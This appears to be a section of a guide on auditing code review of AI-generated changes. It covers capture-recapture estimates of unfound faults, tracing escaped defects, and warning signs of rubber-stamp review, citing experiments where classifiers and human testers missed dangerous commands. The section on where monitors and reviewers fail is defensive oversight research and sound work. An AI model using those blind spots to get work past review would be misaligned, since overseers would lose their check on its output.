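### Estimating how many faults nobody found

Two reviewers who work separately on the same material can give a rough estimate of the faults that neither found. Suppose one finds 40 faults, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's faults. If they also found half of all faults, their 30 would imply a total of 60:

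40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

Together they found 50 different faults, so about 10 would remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark the fish in a first catch, then count how many marked fish turn up in a second.

The calculation assumes that the faults one reviewer finds are no more likely than the rest to be found by the second reviewer. In practice, both tend to find the easy ones. If the material also contained 40 timing-dependent faults that neither reviewer could detect, their counts would be the same and the estimate would still be 60, although the true total would be 100.

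Planted faults show how large this error can be, because the true total is known. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused 143 dangerous commands, the classifier blocked 937, and 137 were in both groups. The formula gives a total of 978 dangerous commands, but there were actually 1,053. The estimate is much further off for the first Opus review and the GPT-5.4 review in Song's study, where the formula gives about 100 errors and Song planted 150. With two AI reviewers, it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

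The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on security and the other on speed, they will share few findings even if together they find nearly everything. False alarms also inflate the estimate. If 8 of the first reviewer's 40 reports and 4 of the second's 30 were wrong, and none of those were on both lists, removing them would lower the estimate from 60 to about 42. Somebody therefore has to confirm the findings before using the formula.

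### Tracing failures back to the check that passed them

When a defect reaches users, the team can find the change that introduced it and check which tests ran, which model or person approved it, how long the review took, and whether anyone raised the problem and then dismissed it. These details help the team choose a remedy, because a missing test needs a different fix from a dismissed warning.

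Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs had passed whatever checks were in place at the time, so catching a third of them is a worthwhile improvement, though about two-thirds would still have been missed. Anthropic doesn't say how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised on the rest of the code.

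Failures take time to appear, so last week's changes will seem better than last year's. The team should compare changes of the same age, for example by counting defects that users reported within 90 days of each merge. Chan and colleagues also suggest recording how long defects take to discover and grouping them by severity. This method finds only faults that somebody noticed, and it may reveal a weakness months after it first mattered. Few companies seem to use it. In the LeadDev survey, 22% of respondents said their organizations tracked defects that escaped review, while 30% said their organizations tracked how much text their AI tools processed.

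### Signs that a review process gives false assurance

False assurance is hard to notice because a check that has stopped working can produce the same records as one that has nothing to find. A reviewer who approves 50 changes in a row may have received good work. If 10% of changes are defective and the reviewer catches 80% of the defective ones, the chance of 50 straight approvals is only about 1.5%. If 1% are defective, the chance is about 67%. A long run of approvals is suspicious only when other evidence suggests that defects are fairly common.

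It is a stronger warning if a person always agrees with the reviewer model, because the process would accept and reject the same work without them. The model may be right every time, or the person may be copying it. The team can test this by asking people to record their own verdict before they see the model's, and by planting faults the model is known to miss. If people miss those too, their time would be better spent on a different kind of check.

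Review times that stay flat as changes grow are another warning. In the company that He and colleagues studied, the average change grew by about 37% when a developer adopted AI, while average review time grew by about 12%. Review time can include waiting, so the time reviewers spent reading may have grown by more or less than 12%. Larger changes may also contain more routine code. The team can re-review a sample of the largest changes and compare their defect rate with that of small ones. If the large changes have a higher rate, authors should have to split them, or reviewers should get more time for them.

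| Sign | Harmless explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Every known defect comes from high-risk changes | The risk ranking works well | Review more low-risk changes at random |
| Reviewers catch every planted fault | The reviewers are very good | Plant subtler faults, and check whether people can recognize them |
| Rejected changes still reach users | Someone had a good reason to overrule the reviewer | Require a named person to record the reason, and test whether the system enforces rejections |
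| Nobody can explain a change they approved | The person who understood it has left | Hold dependent releases until someone understands it |
| Users find more defects than reviewers do | The product has many more users than before | Trace those defects to the checks that passed them |

If one of these tests confirms a problem, telling reviewers to be more careful is probably the weakest response. Anthropic's testers knew they were in a study, and 86% still approved the dangerous command. Reducing the number of approvals, limiting the size of changes or running fewer agents would give people more time for each decision.
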